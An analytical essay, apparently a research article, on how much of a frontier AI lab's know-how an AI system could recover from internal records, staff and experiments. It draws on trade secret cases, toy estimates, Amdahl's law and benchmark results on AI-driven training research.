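An AI system inside a lab has more to learn from than anyone who had to work from stolen plans. It can read about failed attempts as well as finished designs, and it can still ask the people who made them. Some of their skill may also end up in software. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. The K2 Team did something similar when it wrote a program for its routine rollbacks.

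### What an employee may take to a new job

Courts also have to decide what knowledge employees may take with them when they leave a company. Under American federal law, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees may still use their general skill, knowledge and experience elsewhere. An engineer who moves to another lab can therefore use their skill at diagnosing failed runs there, but not the first lab's secret recipe for mixing training data.

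This sounds like the line between tacit and recorded knowledge, but it runs in a different direction.

| | Usually free to use elsewhere | May be a trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | A method from a published paper | The settings file for an unreleased model |
| Only in someone's head | A feel for when a loss curve looks wrong | A confidential data mix the engineer remembers |

Two older cases show that trade secret protection depends little on whether the information was written down. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington State's Supreme Court held that a confidential customer list could be a trade secret even if a former employee had only memorised it. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a chemist keep using formulas he had developed for a previous employer, even though they could be written down. The court regarded them as part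 of the chemist's own technical knowledge.

Failed experiments can be trade secrets too. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, mentions expensive research proving that a process won't work. This protection is hard to enforce in AI research because an engineer who knows that an optimizer failed at a previous lab may never suggest it at the next one.

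Recent cases involving AI companies have mostly been about files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

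These cases can't show how much valuable knowledge is in files and how much is in people's heads. Copying files leaves evidence that a company can use in court, while an engineer who takes only memories leaves little. The law also lets such a person use much of what they remember, so the most successful transfers of know-how may never lead to a lawsuit.

### What very high pay is evidence of

The large sums companies pay experienced AI researchers might suggest that not all the important knowledge is in files. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A few weeks later the New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years.

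Tacit knowledge could explain such pay, but talent alone would be enough to explain it. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year on computing. A researcher whose choices make that money go 2 percent further saves the lab $100 million a year, whether or not they can explain those choices. Deitke was best known for work on open models at Ai2, so Meta was probably not paying mainly for a rival's secrets or decades of experience.

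Secrecy and speed can also raise pay. Someone who has seen which approaches worked at another lab may save a new employer months of experiments, and the employer may pay heavily for that even if it could eventually discover the same things itself. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had agreements that could keep them from joining a competitor for up to a year. A feel for training runs would mostly survive a year's break, but knowledge of the latest experiments would lose much of its value. The agreements suggest that DeepMind was worried partly about rivals learning its recent results, although they also keep talented people away from rivals.

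Hiring a whole team is better evidence of knowledge that exists only among people who work together. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. A team that already works well together may be worth more than the same people hired separately, but hiring everyone at once also saves a lot of recruiting.

If some knowledge exists only among people who work together, researchers should do worse when they leave their colleagues. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that star Wall Street stock analysts who changed firms generally did worse for at least five years. Those who took teammates with them showed no significant decline, and neither did those who moved to firms with better resources. Some of the stars' ability evidently depended on the people around them. But better resources seemed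 to make up for lost colleagues, which would be surprising if those colleagues had shared something no other firm could supply. Nobody has published a similar study of AI researchers, although they move between labs often enough, alone and in groups, to provide plenty of cases.

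## Estimating how much of the barrier internal records remove

Nobody has measured how much of a lab's know-how an AI system could recover from the lab's internal records. The example below uses invented inputs to show how the parts of an estimate fit together and which matter most. A real lab's inputs could be very different.

### A simple model

Imagine a list of everything people need to know to make a frontier model, with each item weighted by its importance so that the weights add up to 1. The items fall into the four kinds: recorded, unwritten but sayable, learnable from examples, and residue. For an AI system to recover an item, the records must contain it, or at least enough evidence to work it out. The system must find that material and then use it well, which includes recognising that it applies. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so they multiply:

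share recovered = sum over the four kinds of (weight × chance recorded × chance found × chance used well)

| Kind | Weight | Recorded | Found | Used well | Recovery rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.360 |
| Unwritten but sayable | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.029 |
| Learnable from examples | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
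| Residue | 0.1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The chance that unwritten knowledge is in the records is 0.2 rather than zero because a reader can sometimes infer it. For example, if a team dropped a dataset the day after a trial model became unstable, a reader can guess why. The 0.7 in the next row is the chance that the lab kept enough examples, with their results, to learn from.

The contributions add up to 0.456, so the system recovers about 46 percent of the know-how, although only 10 percent was residue. The missing 54 points break down as follows:

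- 22 points are in the records, but the system doesn't find them or doesn't use them well.
- 16 points are things that people could explain but that nobody wrote down and the system can't infer.
- 10 points are residue.
- 6 points would have been learnable if the lab had kept the examples.

On these numbers, tacit knowledge in the sense of knowledge that nobody can put into words makes up less than a fifth of what the system lacks. The largest loss comes from the system's own failures, which a better model could reduce without any new records. A system that found and used everything available would recover 68 percent.

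The estimate depends most on the weight given to recorded knowledge. Moving 0.1 of the weight from residue to recorded knowledge raises the total from 46 to 53 percent, and moving 0.2 the other way lowers it to 31 percent. Raising any single chance by 0.1 has less effect. The largest such gain, 4.5 points, comes from using recorded knowledge well 90 percent of the time instead of 80. Outsiders know less about the weight than about any other input, because most published examples come from teams that chose to open their records.

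Questioning staff mainly helps with knowledge that they could explain but haven't written down. If it raises the chance of recovering such knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8, that row contributes 11.5 points instead of 2.9, and the total rises to 54 percent. If staff also pointed the system to every file it would have missed, the total would reach 61 percent. Writing reasons down at the time would work about as well. If engineers did this consistently enough to record all such knowledge, the system would recover 57 percent without interrupting anyone. Neither practice helps with the residue, and both assume that the engineers' explanations are right.

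### Why a good average may not be enough

A weighted sum implies that a lab with half the know-how can do half the work. This is reasonable when the pieces are separate improvements, such as ten unrelated ways to make training slightly cheaper, but misleading when a single missing piece can ruin a run.

Suppose a run needs 20 separate pieces of know-how, and the system has each with probability 0.95. It lacks only one piece on average, but the chance that it has all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of having all 20, it would need to have each with probability of about 0.995. A system that had a 46 percent chance of recovering each piece would almost never have all 20.

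The 36 percent figure assumes that the gaps are independent, and they probably aren't. If most of them came from one deleted chat channel, the system would tend to lack several pieces at once or none, so the chance of having all 20 would be higher. Also, few pieces are completely indispensable. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, for example, started without QK-Norm, and the team added it after the run had trouble. If a system can discover four out of five missing pieces in time to save the run, its chance of having each piece rises from 95 to 99 percent, and its chance of having all 20 to about 82 percent. Whether know-how behaves like a sum or like a chain therefore depends on how hard it is to recover from a gap.

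### Share of know-how is not share of working time

It would be easy to conclude that if 10 percent of the know-how is residue, people must go on doing 10 percent of the work. These are different quantities, but the second also matters, because the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share people still do + automated share / speed-up of the automated part)

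If people still do 10 percent of the work and everything else runs 20 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20), or about 6.9. A project that took 100 days would take 14.5, and people's work would account for 10 of those days. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

The overall speedup is much smaller when AI accelerates only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which generating a design takes 20 percent of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. The paper includes the caveat that real work doesn't happen strictly in sequence. Engineers can, for example, review one change while an agent writes the next. Even so, Anthropic has run into this problem. As its staff produced more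 code with Claude, human code review became a new bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

The residue could take up much more or much less than 10 percent of the time. Deciding whether to risk a huge run may depend on judgment that nobody can explain, but if such decisions take only one day in 100, the overall speed-up in the example would be nearly 17. If analyzing every experiment required the same judgment, and people spent 40 days in 100 on it, the speed-up would be only 2.3. Recovering a large share of the know-how could therefore save little time if the work that depends on the rest takes up much of people's time.

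Economists disagree about how far such bottlenecks would limit automated research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises Jones's argument that the steps hardest to improve will hold back the whole process, and a contrasting model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode if tasks are automated fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the outcome similarly depends on how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks. If it shrinks too slowly, the remaining human tasks eventually set the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a "lack of taste" as one reason that AI agents might help with only some parts of research. For know-how, how quickly people can pass on their remaining judgments therefore matters more than the share they hold today.

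### Finding things out again

A system that can't get know-how from records or people may be able to rediscover it by experiment. In the simple model, if experiments recovered half of everything the system still lacked, including what it had missed or misused in the records, the total would rise from 46 to 73 percent. Experiment may be the main way around the barrier for an outsider with no access to a lab's files.

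The best public test of this is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models. The company gave each agent a script that trains a language model with 124 million parameters, and asked it to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry in a public competition needed 2,600. The agents had eight H200 chips and no internet access, so they couldn't see the competition's records of what other people had tried.

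Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record. It made about half of that progress in the first day, closing about 41 percent of the gap, and took more than another week to make the rest. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. These are each model's best results, and a typical run would have done worse, because the team usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one.

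Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. All the successful ingredients resembled ones in the published literature, which the models had probably seen in training. The models still had to work out which ingredients to combine and how to set them, so the test is better evidence that models can recover a good recipe than that they can recover a secret idea. The models Epoch AI tested had to invent a method they had never seen, and they recovered at most 15 percent of its gain. Prime Intellect's agents also knew that a better recipe existed. Knowing that a result is possible is valuable, as the Glasgow physicists found when a week in Moscow persuaded them to keep trying.

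Nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or treated their own crashes as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. An engineer might call this a feel for experiments, and the models evidently had some of it without access to any lab's records.

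In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent rediscovered a fact that the team had deliberately withheld: repeating a training run with the same random seed gives a slightly different loss, because the chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller improvements with the same compute. The team had also told the agents that the results were slightly noisier than they were, and in 62 runs the agent measured the noise instead of trusting the figure. A wrong number on an old wiki page would probably not have misled those agents for long.

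Anthropic's own test has produced more dramatic results. Each new Claude model is given code that trains a small model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. According to Data Science Dojo, Claude Mythos 5 later reached nearly 70-fold. Anthropic warns against treating such a figure as a real training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Frontier labs have already worked on their code for years, so a 52-fold gain there is very unlikely. Comparing models with people on the same code is more informative.

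OpenAI runs a test like Prime Intellect's on a single H100 chip and scores models by the share of training time they save. The best human solution saves 72.38 percent, making training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that a test this small doesn't show that a model can plan and operate a frontier-scale pretraining run or reduce its risks beforehand. The K2 run illustrates this limit, because its worst failures came after nearly 200,000 steps in a model with 375 billion parameters. Prime Intellect's agents worked with runs of about 3,000 steps in a model three thousand times smaller, and could repeat a run that went wrong.

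Lessons from small models also don't always hold for large ones. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Prime Intellect is unsure whether the methods that win its competition would be useful in real model training.

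### Why computing power limits rediscovery

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee were working at 30 times human speed, which would be 900 times as much thinking. The copies had the same skills as the employees, so the scenario removed the whole knowledge barrier, including any part that internal records would leave in place. The researchers still guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

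The interviews date from March 2024, Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts, and the researchers were very unsure of their estimates. But their reasons still apply to rediscovery. Small experiments mostly take coding time, so AI labour makes many more of them possible, while large ones mostly take computing power. Some techniques work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make models more helpful, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all. A system that tested it on models of that size could have wrongly concluded that it was useless.

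Know-how and computing power can partly replace each other. If a lab's tracker shows that an optimizer failed at full scale and that a bug wasn't the cause, a system with access to the tracker can avoid repeating the experiment. One of Forethought's interviewees doubted that past experiments are much use in deciding where research should go next. They may still help a good deal with a narrower choice, as they did when Wang and colleagues gave models the records of earlier experiments on the same system.

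Recent estimates of progress at Anthropic also show how much computing power matters. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Training compute also contributes to that improvement, so algorithms would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of an increase in labour, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find.

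*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the labour and no extra compute, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that counting this would cut AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. Both calculations depend on simple formulas that nobody has tested well, but both imply that a system with all of a lab's know-how would still make much slower progress if it had few chips.

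### A verdict on the barrier argument

How well the four lines of the barrier argument hold depends on what an AI system can get.

| Line | System inside the lab | Outsider with leaked files | Outsider with public text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier training depends on know-how absent from public text | Probably true | Probably true | Probably true |
| 2. Systems learn from available text and feedback | True, and a great deal is available | True, and some of the lab's text is available | True, and little of the lab's text is available |
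| 3. So they lack the know-how | False for much of it | Partly true | Mostly true at first |
| 4. So they can't automate frontier research without human-like learning on the job | Does not follow | Does not follow | Does not follow |

The verdict on Line 1 is the same everywhere because the line is only about public text. Labs behave as if Line 1 were true. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has an interest in treating its information as valuable, but it also had a reason to let METR publish the evidence behind a report on its safety. The word "depends" is more doubtful. Prime Intellect's agents recovered most of a human recipe without the records behind it, so at least some know-how is useful but not indispensable.

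Line 2 is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because "feedback" includes experimental results, and a system that can run experiments is not limited to what people have written. The resources available inside a lab include code, logs, chat, staff and a large supply of chips.

For a system inside the lab, line 3 is therefore false of much of the know-how. It remains true of the residue, of unrecorded reasons that the system can't infer, and of anything the system can't find. Line 4 fails even if those gaps are large. The pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that don't learn on the job as a new employee does. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis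 of specific bottlenecks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers. AI can't yet replace a frontier lab's researchers, but neither assessment establishes that missing know-how is the reason. The models' weaknesses on tasks where they had the facts suggest that it is only part of the reason.

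An outsider with leaked files would be in a worse position than the lab's own system. Suppose the leak contained 60 percent of the records, and the outsider's system found only 70 percent of what it needed in them because nobody could explain the codenames. With the other inputs unchanged, it would recover about 22 percent of the know-how instead of 46 percent. It also couldn't question staff, and the files would stop at the date of the leak. But a thief who knows what to look for will take the most valuable files, so a small leak could be worth much more than its share of the archive. The files are also worth more to a rival with enough chips to use them than to a start-up that can't afford a full-size run.

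For an outsider with only public text, line 3 mostly holds at first. Experiments can then fill many of the gaps that show up in small models, but relearning lessons that appear only at full scale takes as many resources as learning them did the first time. An outsider who rents a frontier model may also face limits on its use, since Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Fable 5 passes requests about frontier model development to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Such an outsider may well fail to match a frontier lab, but secrecy, a shortage of chips and limits on access would be enough to explain the failure. More chips or a few experienced hires might help more than a breakthrough in learning on the job.
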